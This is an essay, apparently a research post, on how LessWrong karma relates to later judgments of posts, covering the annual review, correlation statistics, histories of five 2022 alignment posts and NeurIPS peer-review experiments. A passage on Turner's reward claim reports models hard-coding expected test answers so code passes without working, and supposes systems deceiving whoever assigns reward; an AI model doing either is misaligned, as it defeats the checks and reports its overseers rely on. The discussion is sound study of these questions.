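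Outsiders could record LessWrong's public scores and list positions every few minutes. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) did this about every two minutes with Reddit's feed of popular posts. But outsiders couldn't see how many people opened a LessWrong post, and the site now chooses half of the main list separately for many readers. Only LessWrong's team could match each vote to what that voter had seen, and it would need to protect voters' privacy when sharing the data.

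The records would have to start at publication and, unlike those in the Digg study, include posts that never reached the front page. Researchers should also test their forecasts on posts published later than those used to build the model. When Dubach did this with his titles, the accuracy of his combined models fell from 0.714 to 0.693, because random splits had put similar stories in both the training and test sets.

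## Annual review votes compared with karma

The annual review is the closest thing LessWrong has to a later judgment of a post's merit, because members vote again after weeks of written criticism. If the second vote ranks posts very differently from karma, their first reception didn't completely settle their standing. Agreement between the two rankings could mean either that the first readers judged well or that their verdict influenced the second vote.

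### How the review works

LessWrong names each review after the year its posts appeared. The 2024 review therefore opened in December 2025, and the team published the results in February 2026. According to the announcement, *Are we full of bullshit?*, it had three phases:

1. Members nominate posts by casting preliminary votes. A post needs at least two positive votes to go further.
2. For about a month, people write reviews, which are special comments that assess a post. A post needs at least one to reach the final vote.
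3. Members vote again, after at least skimming the written reviews. Moderators treat the result as a strong guide when they choose the year's best posts for permanent display.

Voters rate a post's importance as an intellectual contribution. A 1 means the post was good, a 4 that it was quite important, and a 9 that it was a crucial piece of progress; voters can also give negative ratings. Each voter has 500 points, and a vote of strength n uses n(n + 1)/2 of them, so the three positive votes use 1, 10 and 45. This is a form of quadratic voting, in which the number of points a vote uses rises roughly with the square of its strength. A voter can add 99 to the posts' combined totals by giving eleven posts a 9, which uses 495 points, or 200 by giving fifty posts a 4, which uses all 500. If a voter exceeds 500 points, the site scales down all of their votes.

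In practice, the points budget limits only the most active voters. Of the 363 people who voted in the 2024 review, 228 cast fewer than six votes. Five votes at the maximum strength of 9 use 225 points, so these people could give every post they liked the maximum without running out. One user thought the budget was too large because only very active members could use it all, which gave them more influence.

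Anyone can write a review, but only users whose accounts are older than the posts under review can vote (Raemon, 2024, *The 2023 LessWrong Review*). For posts from 2023, the account had to predate 1 January 2023. This rule presumably discourages people from signing up to sway the result, but it also excludes later readers, who are the least likely to remember how a post was first received.

The users with the most influence over karma also have the most influence over the review. Only users with at least 1,000 karma could vote in the first review, and for some years afterwards their votes counted three times as much as other people's. Since the 2023 review, the site has multiplied each vote by the voter's strong-vote power, according to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*. Reaching 1,000 karma now raises a ballot's weight by only a fifth, from 5 to 6, but the largest gap between two voters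 has grown, because a few users have a weight of 14 and a newcomer has a weight of 1.

### How many posts get through

| Year of posts | Written | Nominated | Reviewed, with a positive total | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5,330 | 579 | 161 | 50 |
| 2023 | 6,264 | 662 | 209 | 50 |
| 2024 | 4,826 | 671 | 196 | 50 |

About 14% of posts from 2024 got a nomination and 1% won a place. Turnout has grown since the first review, when *2018 Review* counted 59 voters out of 430 eligible. It rose to 88 for 2019, 238 for 2021 and 408 for 2023, then fell to 363 for 2024.

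Many posts drop out of the annual review because nobody writes a review of them. In the 2022 review, 363 posts had enough votes to go forward, but only 168 got a written review, according to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*. The other 195 missed the final vote, though nobody had argued against them.

All the reviews so far have opened between 21 November and 5 December, so the review of 2025 posts should open in late 2026.

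### The published correlations

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 2018 review: karma and review votes | 0.355 |
| The same, without one outlier | 0.425 |
| 2018 review: karma and place in the final ranking | 0.46 |
| EA Forum: karma rank and rank in a ten-year review | 0.47 |

LessWrong users calculated the first three figures after the team released the 2018 votes. One of these users said voters had marked down the outlier post because of its author. Taken at face value, these figures mean that karma accounts for 13% to 21% of the variation in the 2018 results. But only 75 posts reached the final vote, so the 95% confidence interval around 0.355 runs from about 0.14 to 0.54.

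For 2019 there is no correlation figure, only Habryka's statement in *2019 Review* that the team had seen "little correlation" between karma and the vote in either of the first two years. He considered this an important check on whether the review was worth the effort, because the team would learn almost nothing new from a ranking that repeated karma. Since his description also covers 2018, when the correlation was about 0.4, the 2019 figure may well have been similar.

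His check can detect whether review votes copy karma, but not whether they are just noise. If members had voted at random, the correlation with karma would have been close to zero, and the review would have passed the check.

The EA Forum held its own review of everything posted before 2021, for much the same reasons as LessWrong, and announced it in *Effective Altruism The First Decade Forum Review*. Nathan Young's *Karma Police* compares the top 150 posts in that review with the top 371 by karma, adjusted for the forum's growth. More than half of the 150 were missing from the karma list, and Young gave each of these a karma rank of 1,000. His figure of 0.47 for the agreement between the two rankings depends heavily on that invented rank, and mostly shows that posts near the top of the review were more likely to be on the karma list. Young thought karma had earned a passing grade.

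Another EA Forum user compared karma with one researcher's estimates of the impact of eight prize-winning posts. The correlation was about 0.4, but with only eight posts it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3).

Nobody appears to have published a correlation between review votes and karma for LessWrong's reviews of 2020 or later. The rankings for 2021 to 2023 list posts in order without their karma, so a new calculation would need karma scores from another source. Those scores should date from before each review opened, because today's karma partly reflects the review itself. A written review puts an old post back on the front page, and winning posts stay on display long afterward.

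### Why a correlation of 0.4 is hard to interpret

The posts that reach the final vote mostly had high karma to begin with, and leaving out the rest lowers the correlation. Statisticians call this range restriction. Suppose eight posts would get these scores if everyone voted on all of them:

| Post | Karma | Review score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 160 | 60 |
| B | 140 | 80 |
| C | 120 | 50 |
| D | 100 | 70 |
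| E | 80 | 40 |
| F | 60 | 20 |
| G | 40 | 30 |
| H | 20 | 10 |

Across all eight posts, the correlation is 0.86, and the four posts with the most karma are also the four best in the review. If only those four reach the final vote, the correlation among them is exactly zero, so someone who saw only the results might wrongly conclude that karma was useless.

The effect is probably large on LessWrong. In *The LessWrong Team Was Selling Dollars For 86 Cents*, a user counted 4,244 posts from 2024, of which 364 had at least 100 karma. (The organisers' total is 4,826, so they must have counted differently.) If karma and review scores both followed a bell curve and had a correlation of 0.7 across all 4,244 posts, the correlation among those 364 would be only about 0.37. Real karma is more skewed than a bell curve, and nominations don't follow karma exactly, but a figure like the one for 2018 is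 compatible with a much stronger relationship across the whole site.

Noise also lowers the correlation between karma and review scores. Suppose karma from two parallel copies of LessWrong correlated at 0.7, and review scores from two separate groups of voters correlated at 0.6. Even if karma and the review measured exactly the same thing, their correlation would be √(0.7 × 0.6), or about 0.65.

*The LessWrong 2022 Review* lists the leading posts after the nomination phase, which gives some idea of how much review votes vary. The order of the top 13 at that point has a rank correlation of 0.62 with their final order. All 13 finished in the top 18, but one fell from third to fifteenth. Some voters presumably changed their minds after reading the written reviews, so not all of this movement is noise. Looking only at the leaders also lowers the correlation, while the overlap in voters between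 the two phases raises it.

The order of lower-ranked posts probably means less. *Prizes for the 2021 Review* describes two posts far ahead of the rest, a cluster of six or seven behind them, and then a smooth tail with no clear cutoff. A few more voters could move a post in that tail into or out of the top 50.

Other influences raise the correlation regardless of the posts' merit. Voters can see a post's karma when they open it. The first review hid authors' names and shuffled the posts, but Raemon says the team has since moved towards helping people sort through them efficiently. Before the final vote in the 2024 review, *Deeper Reviews for the top 15 of the 2024 Review* also listed the 50 leading posts as of 1 January. The team did not keep updating that list, because it wanted to discourage strategic voting.

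Readership also affects review scores, because people mostly vote on posts they have read and a review score, like karma, is a sum of votes. If 100 people give a popular post a 1, ten specialists give an obscure post a 9, and all voters have equal weight, the popular post wins by 100 to 90. Extra readers from an early lead can therefore raise both a post's karma and its later review score.

One user noticed that karma and review votes in 2018 rose together up to about 150 karma, after which the pattern became unclear. The user took this as weak evidence of information cascades, because very high scores seemed to result partly from voters responding to karma itself. That is possible, but few posts scored that high, and another commenter thought the pattern looked good apart from three extreme posts at the top. The site also changed its voting rules in June 2018. Before then, every vote counted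 at the voter's full strength, which may have inflated the scores of popular posts from the first half of the year.

### Do experienced users vote differently?

In the 2020 review, voters overall put microCOVID.org, a tool for estimating Covid risk, in first place. Users with at least 1,000 karma preferred a draft report on AI timelines, and Alignment Forum members preferred it by a wide margin. Otherwise, the overall and higher-karma top tens were almost the same, differing only in which of two posts came tenth. The organisers saw no major differences in 2019 either, in the top ten or the top 40 to 50.

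However, the list for all voters includes the experienced ones, who made up 61 of the 88 voters in 2019, so the two lists were bound to look alike. A fairer comparison would set experienced users' votes against everyone else's. The split over first place in 2020 suggests this might show real differences, particularly on technical AI posts.

This affects how well the review can test early karma. If alignment researchers and general readers value different posts, a technical post could have modest karma and a modest review score even though most of the people able to check it think highly of it.

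### What the review can correct

Members passed over at least 314 of the 364 posts from 2024 with 100 karma or more, since only 50 posts won a place in the review's top 50. When a post reaches 100 karma, a LessWrong bot opens a market on whether it will make the top 50 on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. The bot starts the market at 14%, based on the ratio of 50 to 364.

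But readers probably hadn't misjudged most of those 314 posts. The user who counted them made play money by betting against fundraisers, obituaries, April Fools' jokes, the community survey and lists of project ideas. Readers had good reasons to upvote such posts, but no reason to call them lasting contributions a year later. Traders can often tell such posts from lasting contributions well in advance. In a June 2026 copy of Manifold's *Markets by Less Wrong*, they gave an announcement of a book's release a 3% chance in the 2025 review and *The Rise of Parasitic AI* a 91% chance. A fundraiser's low review score is therefore little evidence that members corrected an early mistake. An argument that had high karma and then did badly after people had examined it would be better evidence.

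Such arguments may never reach the final vote, because a post needs two positive votes to get a written review and drops out if everyone now thinks it was wrong. One user proposed an "anti-review" to find posts that had been widely loved and turned out to be false or confused. Someone replied that readers could get the same list by comparing the most upvoted posts with the review results. That comparison would find posts that members no longer endorse, but it would also include jokes, old news and good posts that nobody reviewed.

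One user pointed out that the rules also give critics a reason to stay quiet. If a post has no written review, a critic who writes one qualifies it for the final vote and puts it back on the front page, where its supporters may notice it. A critic could wait for someone else to write a favourable review first, but few people would bother. The user suggested that critical reviews shouldn't count towards the review requirement.

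Criticism can still affect how people see a winner. A written review with at least 10 karma now appears beside the post wherever the site features it, and the 2023 winner has one in which the reviewer argues against its whole line of research. This may do more to correct a post's standing than moving it down a few places, because new readers see the objection along with the praise. But it depends on people writing good criticism, and the organisers extended the discussion phase of the 2024 review because the leading posts hadn't been assessed thoroughly enough.

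The review is worse at finding good posts that few people noticed. Suppose 363 people take part, and two posts are equally good in the eyes of their readers, 10% of whom would nominate them. If 40% of participants have read the first post, it would get about 15 nominations on average. If only 2% have read the second, it would get 0.7 on average and have about a 16% chance of getting the necessary two. The nominations page adds to the difference because it shows members the posts that they voted on, commented on or read.

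A post with committed supporters can also rank low. After the 2019 results, one reader was surprised at the low rank of *Thoughts on Human Models*, which they considered one of the five or so most important posts in five years for people working on AI safety. They hadn't reviewed it, partly for lack of time and partly because they worked with one of its authors. In the long debate that followed under the results announcement, another researcher found most of the post's arguments unconvincing. The low rank may have been right, but the debate came too late to inform the vote.

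LessWrong could estimate how many good posts the review process misses by choosing 100 posts at random from those with less than 100 karma and paying people to review them without seeing the scores or the authors' names. There were about 3,880 such posts in 2024. If one in a hundred deserved to be selected, that would be about 39 posts, almost as many as the review selects.

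## How the standing of contested alignment posts changed

The history of a single post can suggest why it gained or lost standing, which totals from the annual review can't show. To avoid picking posts that fit a theory, this section covers the five that had the most preliminary votes in the 2022 review when *The LessWrong 2022 Review* listed the leaders in December 2023. They were chosen without regard to what happened afterwards, but they include posts that rose, fell and stayed where they were.

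Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote two of the five posts, *AGI Ruin* and *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, answered *AGI Ruin* in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. The other two are about how trained AI systems work: Janus's *Simulators* and Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target*. All five appeared between April and September 2022.

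| Post | Karma before the review | Karma after reviews | Place by karma | Place at nomination | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AGI Ruin* | 870 | 905 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *Death With Dignity* | 334 | 338 | 26 | 2 | 2 |
| *Simulators* | 612 | 606 | 4 | 3 | 15 |
| *Where I agree and disagree* | – | 887 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| *Reward is not the optimization target* | 341 | 375 | 16 | 5 | 5 |

The karma figures from before the review probably date from mid-December 2023. The places by karma use the later figures. (The ranking in *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* counts from 0, so its numbers are one lower than the final places here.)

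Even the earlier scores include more than a year of votes, so they don't show how the posts did in their first days. But at least two of the posts attracted attention quickly. Podcasts released full readings of Christiano's post and *Simulators*, the latter nearly two hours long, within three days of each post's publication.

### A prediction of ruin and a reply to it

*AGI Ruin* lists Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. One of his reasons is that people must align a sufficiently powerful system on the first critical try, because nobody will be left to learn from a failure. He introduced the post as a poorly organized list of rants, which he published because he had failed several times to write a better one.

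Christiano replied two weeks later. He thought Yudkowsky underrated how much researchers can learn by trial and error on systems too weak to be catastrophic. He doubted that stopping others from building dangerous AI would require a single decisive action by someone with an aligned system. He also thought Yudkowsky sometimes treated "no known method obviously works" as if it meant "nobody can solve this in time".

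Readers gave the two posts almost the same karma, 905 and 887, and the review placed them first and third. The 905 points therefore can't mean that LessWrong accepted Yudkowsky's conclusion. Many people presumably upvoted both posts because they wanted to see the argument, which is how the site asks them to vote.

One commenter had privately listed disagreements with *AGI Ruin* before reading Christiano's, and found that the two lists overlapped a lot. This is some evidence that people arrived at the objections independently. But this is only one case, and the commenter had probably followed the same debates as Christiano for years.

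*AGI Ruin* is the clearest case of a post whose standing held steady, since it came first on every measure. That doesn't show that its arguments survived criticism, because reviewers rate posts on importance. Someone who thinks Yudkowsky is wrong could still give the post a 9 for setting out a position that everyone else had to answer.

Other replies to *AGI Ruin* did much worse in the review than Christiano's. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* had 395 points, more than *Death With Dignity*, but finished 116th. Perhaps voters found a survey of a team's opinions useful at the time but didn't consider it a lasting contribution.

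### How *Death With Dignity* rose

In *Death With Dignity*, published on 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would very probably not survive AGI. He suggested that people should judge their work by how much it improved the odds of survival, even if those odds stayed terrible, and called this dying with dignity.

The post ranked 26th by karma but finished second. Written reviews can't explain the difference, because the post was already second when the nomination phase ended and only one person reviewed it. The size of the audience in April 2022 doesn't explain it either. Three days after the post appeared, a user called lc published *What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like*, which got 674 points, about twice as many as the earlier post, and finished 29th.

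The most likely explanation is that readers judge posts differently when they give karma than when they vote in the review. A reader might think this post was important without wanting more posts announcing that everyone will probably die. The post also had 545 comments, more than any other leading post of the year except *AGI Ruin*, which suggests that it divided readers. If so, downvotes may have cancelled many of its upvotes, and a record of individual votes could show whether they did. Another possibility is that people still remembered the phrase "death with dignity" 20 months later but had forgotten posts they once liked more.

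Jeffrey Ladish disagreed with Yudkowsky's framing in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. In card games, an "out" is a card that could still win the game, and Ladish wanted people to look for the situations in which humanity could still win. His reply appeared four days after Yudkowsky's post and got 279 points, only 59 fewer than the original. But nobody reviewed it, so it missed the final vote.

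Thus, although the two posts differed only slightly in karma, one placed second and the other did not place. Someone who now browses the best posts of 2022 will find Yudkowsky's slogan there but not the reply.

### How *Simulators* fell

GPT and similar language models learn how text tends to continue by predicting the next piece of it. From different openings, they can produce many different characters, such as a helpful assistant or a villain in a story, which Janus calls simulacra. Janus argued that these models are not agents with goals, genies that carry out orders, or oracles that answer questions, which is how earlier writers on AI risk had mostly imagined AI systems.

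*Simulators* fell from third at nomination to fifteenth in the final ranking, the largest fall among the 13 posts that led at nomination. It received eight written reviews, while no other leading post of 2022 had more than three. Habryka of the LessWrong team wrote one of the most critical reviews, in which he thought the central claim was wrong and had seen many people draw confident, mistaken conclusions from it.

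Habryka's main argument was that predicting a text can be much harder than producing it. Suppose a web page contains the line "8,051 = 83 × 97". The writer could have started with 83 and 97 and multiplied them. A model that reads "8,051" and must predict the rest has to find the factors, and imitating what the writer did would not help. Habryka concluded that GPT solves many problems without simulating the process that produced the text.

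Defenders replied that Habryka had misread the claim. In their view, the text is what changes over time, and GPT supplies the rule for each step, as the laws of physics do for the planets in a simulated solar system. GPT does not, on this view, contain a simulation of the writer. Habryka answered that this would make almost any step-by-step system a simulator, including AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, and he asked what anyone could predict from such a broad idea. One defender replied that AlphaZero, unlike GPT, can't take the first 20 moves of a game by the chess champion Magnus Carlsen and continue in his style, because its training rewards winning rather than imitation.

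The argument probably lost *Simulators* some votes, but the timing and the ranks can't prove it. *Epistemic Legibility*, a post about making one's reasoning easy to check, fell eight places in the same period, though it had only one written review. Some of the eight reviews of *Simulators* may have been written after the vote, and several of them were favourable. Habryka acknowledged that he might have misunderstood the post, and that it might give people a useful picture even if its specific statements were wrong.

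Newer models helped the reputation of *Simulators* with some readers. Janus published the post about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, whose assistant persona fits the description of a simulacrum well. One defender agreed with Habryka that "simulators" was perhaps the wrong word, but thought the post had captured the most surprising AI development in years, which was that training on text can copy intelligence from data. Scott Alexander explained the idea on his own blog, where people who didn't read LessWrong could find it.

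Another reviewer at first thought the post obvious but later found it very useful, because the word "simulator" let him answer many different mistakes with a single remark. He was puzzled that people kept making the same mistakes. Whenever he pointed one out, people agreed and upvoted his comment, but others went on talking about GPT as a single being with its own beliefs and plans. If he was right, the post's karma overstated how much the idea had changed people's thinking.

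### How Turner's claim about reward changed

In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries actions and receives a numerical reward, which the training process uses to determine which behaviour to strengthen. Many people expected a sufficiently capable system to eventually pursue the reward itself. It might then seize control of whatever produces the reward and stop doing its task.

Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training does not, by default, produce agents that seek reward. His main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time the robot puts trash in a bin.

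1. While the robot is putting trash away, its decisions depend on things like where the trash and the bin are.
2. The reward strengthens the computations that led to those decisions, so the robot comes to pursue clean rooms.
3. Later, the robot learns that the button changes its own habits. If it pressed the button repeatedly, it would become a robot that presses buttons and leaves trash on the floor.
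4. A robot that cares about trash therefore has a reason not to press it.

Turner accepted that a system could learn to care about reward, as some people care about pleasure, but thought this needed a specific explanation. He credits Steve Byrnes, another alignment researcher, with briefly pointing out part of the problem earlier, and says several others he had met already understood it.

He later recalled that *AGI Ruin* relied on the mistaken view of reward and that nobody else had objected, although he believed it was the most upvoted post in LessWrong's history. If he is right, nobody challenged a very popular post on this point for seven weeks, until his own post appeared. But he is recalling his own objection, and someone else may have raised it in the 701 comments on *AGI Ruin*.

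Turner changed his post twice before the review. In November 2022, he corrected its description of what reward strengthens, because the original wording was not true in general. In September 2023, he added that the post was about methods that adjust a system's behaviour directly, without having it plan with a model of the world. Early voters therefore upvoted a broader and partly incorrect version, and their votes still count towards the corrected version's score.

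The narrower claim answers part of a common objection. One critic thought it unhelpful to ask whether reward is the target, since the answer depends on the system. If an agent plans by searching for actions that score well on a reward function, it is reasonable to call reward its target. A favourable reviewer also thought Turner went a little too far, but said he was right to attack the assumption that trained systems pursue reward by definition. The reviewer had made that mistake himself.

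*Reward IS the Optimization Target*, a September 2022 post arguing the opposite view, was much less popular, with −2 points. Readers may have downvoted it for weak arguments, its conclusion, or both. Either way, its score is a poor guide to whether AI systems might pursue reward, a possibility that researchers on the site still take seriously. In January 2026, for example, *Fitness-Seekers: Generalizing the Reward-Seeking Threat Model* got 100 points.

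Newer models then seemed to behave in ways that counted against Turner's view. When asked to write a program, some models wrote the expected answers to the tests directly into the code, so the program passed them without working. People called this "reward hacking" and asked whether reward was the target after all. Turner almost agreed, and started drafting a post to admit that some of his predictions had been wrong.

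He decided instead that the term covers two different things. A model that hard-codes test answers has found an unintended way to meet the stated requirements. A model that pursues reward for its own sake would rather get reward than finish the task. Turner had written only about the second kind, and in December 2025 he argued that there was still no good evidence that it arises on its own from ordinary training.

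But he also gave up one of his 2022 arguments, that a system would learn to care about other things before it knew what reward was. Language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. They have also read many stories in which clever AIs seek reward, and may come to see themselves that way. For these and other reasons, he now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022.

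He also said what would prove him wrong. A system trained in the ordinary way would have to choose more reward over a completed task more than 70% of the time, across many kinds of task. It would also have to interfere with the reward signal itself, for example by deceiving whoever assigns the reward.

Turner's reassessment got 49 points, about an eighth of the original's 375. GreaterWrong lists the posts and comments that link to the original, sorted by karma, and the reassessment is below more than 50 others. A reader who finds the 2022 post there could easily miss Turner's latest view of it. The reassessment may deserve a lower score because it repeats much of the original, but it matters more to those readers than its position suggests.

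### When an idea spreads further than its score

Links from other pages on the site are one measure of how much people use an idea. These six posts from 2022 had the most such links by about December 2023.

| Post | Karma | Links | Final place in the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AGI Ruin* | 870 | 159 | 1 |
| *Simulators* | 612 | 128 | 15 |
| *A central AI alignment problem* | 273 | 97 | 43 |
| *Without specific countermeasures* | 367 | 84 | 10 |
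| *Death With Dignity* | 334 | 74 | 2 |
| *Reward is not the optimization target* | 341 | 63 | 5 |

*A central AI alignment problem*, by Nate Soares of MIRI, had the least karma of any post in the table but the third-most links. Soares argued that an AI's abilities might suddenly extend far beyond the situations it was trained on, while its good behaviour did not. He called this the "sharp left turn". The phrase prompted discussion, and in January 2025 a review of that discussion got 228 points. Someone who looked only at karma or the annual review would underestimate how often people referred to the idea.

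By contrast, Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky had the second-highest karma of any 2022 post but is not among the six with the most links. This may be because it answers many separate points and doesn't introduce one named idea that later writers need to cite.

A link is not necessarily an endorsement, however, and some of the pages that mention the sharp left turn argue against it, such as *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Authors also link to their own posts. Turner wrote 17 of the 63 links to his post (27%), while for the other posts in the table the author's share was at most 7%. Links from popular posts also reach more people. The pages that linked to *Death With Dignity* averaged 110 karma, compared with 60 for those that linked to *Simulators*.

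Some ideas from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum stay in use long after the original post has left the front page. In the 2019 review, users with at least 1,000 karma ranked Christiano's *What failure looks like*, about how people might lose control of AI, first. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, came second. It described how training could produce a system that pursues its own goal, which may differ from the one the developers trained it for. It called such a system a mesa-optimizer, and the problem of making its goal match the developers' is now known as inner alignment.

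Hubinger and colleagues' terms stayed in use after agreement with their way of dividing up the alignment problem faded. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, which finished 13th in the 2022 review, argues that separating inner alignment from outer alignment, the choice of a good training goal, makes the problem harder. Critics of a framework like this have to use its vocabulary. In 2026, a philosophy paper on what goes wrong when a measure becomes a target still cited Hubinger and colleagues alongside later machine learning work.

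People can also use a term without understanding it well. The favourable reviewer of Turner's post had first learned about inner alignment from *Risks from Learned Optimization* and its popularizations. He could repeat terms such as "mesa-optimizer" but found them confusing, and Turner's post made the problem clear to him. If influence were measured by how often people use a term, he would have counted as influenced by the earlier work before he understood it.

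Turner's idea was still in use four years later. At least a dozen posts from the first seven months of 2026 link to his original post. Several are about whether newer training methods produce systems that seek reward, so the interest comes at least partly from research that didn't exist when people first voted on it.

### Changes in the audience and renewed exposure

The top seven posts in the 2022 review are all about AI. One participant attributed this more to the audience than to the posts, because AI had become the site's main subject since 2022 and the readership had changed accordingly. He suggested splitting the ranking into two lists of 25, one for AI and one for everything else. With a single list, he argued, authors would have less reason to write about other subjects, and people who came for only one kind of post would have a reason to vote the other kind down.

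A change of audience could have raised all five posts relative to posts on other subjects, but it can't easily explain differences among the five. The change also may not have come from newcomers. If the 2022 review excluded accounts created after the start of that year, as the next review did for its own year, the voters were established members, and their interests would have had to change after ChatGPT made AI risk seem more urgent.

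Renewed exposure seems to have had mixed effects on karma. Between the two sets of scores in the first table, Turner's post gained 34 points, or 10%, and *AGI Ruin* gained 35, or 4%. *Death With Dignity* gained only 4 points even though it came second in the review, and *Simulators* lost 6. The small gain for *Death With Dignity* suggests that being on display isn't enough to raise a score. But upvotes and downvotes from new readers may have cancelled out, and the later scores may have been recorded too soon after the results for the display to have had much effect.

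The scores of two other posts from 2022 can be compared over a longer period. *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, which covers similar ground to Turner's post, had 311 points after the reviews and 353 by July 2026. A survey of what everyone in technical alignment was doing went from 413 to 415 in the same time. *Models Don't "Get Reward"* finished 39th and won a permanent place in the display of the year's best posts, while the survey came 56th and did not. The display may have brought the first post its extra readers. But a survey of the field goes out of date quickly, and debates about reward hacking made the other post more relevant, so it might have gained more points than the survey anyway.

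### What the histories leave out

All five posts were popular, with at least 334 points each before the review. They can show what happens to well-known posts under later scrutiny, but not how many good posts never became well known. A post that dropped out of view after a few hours usually has no written reviews, replies or links, so there is almost no record of its history.

*Inner and outer alignment* did well without exceptional karma. It had only about 150 points in July 2026 and wasn't among the top 20 at nomination, but it finished 13th, two places above *Simulators*. Most posts get far fewer than 150 points, though, so this is weak evidence about posts that stopped at 10.

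Nobody can know what *AGI Ruin* would have scored in 2022 without its first hundred votes or under an unknown name. Yudkowsky wrote two of the five posts and is the subject of a third, and an organiser of the review joked about noticing a theme among the leading posts. His name could have influenced the results for all three.

It can also be hard to tell whether voters rejected an idea or just the post that presented it. *Thoughts on Human Models* argued that it may be safer to build advanced AI that lacks detailed knowledge of people. Its low rank in 2019, a tie for 76th place, surprised one reader but not Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote it. He had been promoting the idea at conferences for several years with little success. He guessed that people lost interest because he could tell them what to avoid but not what to do instead.

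During the debate after the vote, he decided that the post had also failed to give his real reason. He thought that some of an AI's reasoning about people would be safe, but that it would be very hard to tell this from the dangerous kind, and easier to check that the AI was thinking only about something like better transistors.

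## Peer review consistency as a benchmark for voting

Votes on LessWrong look noisy. Karma and review votes correlated at only about 0.4 in 2018, and *Simulators* fell twelve places during one annual review. But expert reviewers also disagree, even when they have weeks to read a paper and must explain their verdict. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has measured this disagreement by sending the same papers to two separate committees.

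### The NeurIPS experiments

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, look back at the first experiment, which they ran as the conference's program chairs in 2014. They randomly divided the reviewers into two groups and had both review about 10% of the 1,678 submissions. The groups disagreed about 43 (26%) of the 166 papers that completed the process.

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the test in 2021, when NeurIPS had more than five times as many submissions (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). They drew a new pair of committees for each of 882 papers and didn't tell the reviewers that a second copy existed. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%.

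Because committees reject most submissions, they would often agree even if they chose papers at random. In 2021, they accepted 22.7% of the papers on average. Two committees choosing at random at that rate would both accept a given paper about 5% of the time (0.227 × 0.227), and exactly one would accept it about 35% of the time (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). The table uses a rate of 25% for 2014.

| Outcome | 2014, actual | 2014, by lot | 2021, actual | 2021, by lot |
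|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both committees accept | 13% | 6% | 11% | 5% |
| Only one accepts | 26% | 38% | 23% | 35% |
| Neither accepts | 61% | 56% | 66% | 60% |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49% | 75% | 51% | 77% |

About half of the accepted papers would therefore have been rejected by different reviewers. The 2014 experiment was small, so the true share that year could have been from a little over a third to nearly two thirds, but the 2021 result is more precise and almost the same.

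The 2021 committees disagreed 35% less often than they would have by drawing lots, compared with 31% less often in 2014. The apparent improvement comes from 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews and that were counted as agreements. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) leaves these papers out and gets a disagreement rate of 26.6%, which is 31% lower than drawing lots would produce, the same as in 2014.

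Many of the disagreements were about borderline papers. The area chairs, who lead the discussion of each paper and recommend a decision, had marked which decisions could easily have gone the other way. Counting those decisions as agreements lowers the 2021 disagreement rate from 23% to 16%. When chairs later saw the other committee's reviews, they described the paper as borderline, with no real dispute, in 48% of their answers, stood by their own committee in 45%, and said the other committee was right in 7%.

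In other cases, one committee found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof. A forum has an advantage here because a commenter who spots the error can tell every later reader about it.

The 2021 committees agreed least about which papers were outstanding. One recommended 29 papers for special presentations and the other 25, but only three were on both lists. LessWrong's curation and annual review also pick a few posts from many, so both may be similarly unreliable. The comparison isn't exact, because many more people vote in the annual review than sit on a committee.

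Huang considers the 2014 and 2021 experiments the only direct measurements of how often a second committee would change a decision. He estimated the rate indirectly for ICLR, using 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025. He measured how much reviewers of the same paper differed, then simulated two committees with that amount of noise. The simulated committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers, with no clear trend over time. Adding reviewers reduced disagreement only moderately, for example from 30% with two reviewers to 24% with four in 2025.

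These are exploratory results from a preprint by one independent researcher, and the method probably makes reviewing look too consistent. When Huang tested it against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, assuming four reviewers per paper, it gave 21.9% instead of the actual 26.6%.

### Why agreement within a group can mislead

Cortes and Lawrence divided each reviewer's score into three parts:

score = quality of the paper + leniency of the reviewer + personal opinion of this paper

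"Quality" here means only the part of the score that reviewers of the same paper share. With leniency removed, quality had a variance of 1.28 and personal opinion 1.27, so about half of the remaining variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share.

Averaging several reviews should reduce the effect of personal opinion. With n reviewers on each committee, the model predicts that two committees' average scores will have a correlation of

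1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/n)

The predicted correlation is 0.50 for single reviewers and 0.75 for committees of three. Cortes and Lawrence compare the 0.50 with the actual correlation of 0.55 and consider the two consistent. But each paper had at least three reviewers, so the 0.55 should be compared with 0.75, and it is much lower. Huang's model also overestimates agreement in the 2021 experiment, where it predicts 0.67 for committees of four and the actual figure was 0.59.

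One likely reason is that reviewers on the same committee influence each other. They can change their scores after discussing the paper, and a model that uses only the final scores wrongly attributes the resulting agreement to the paper's quality. Huang cites Gao and colleagues, who found that reviewers at a language-processing conference moved their scores towards those of their co-reviewers. In the 2021 experiment, discussion raised the correlation between the two committees' scores only from 0.575 to 0.586.

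Agreement among forum voters is even weaker evidence than agreement among peer reviewers, because voters can see the total before they vote. Even if hundreds of people vote and 90% of them upvote, much of that agreement may come from herding.

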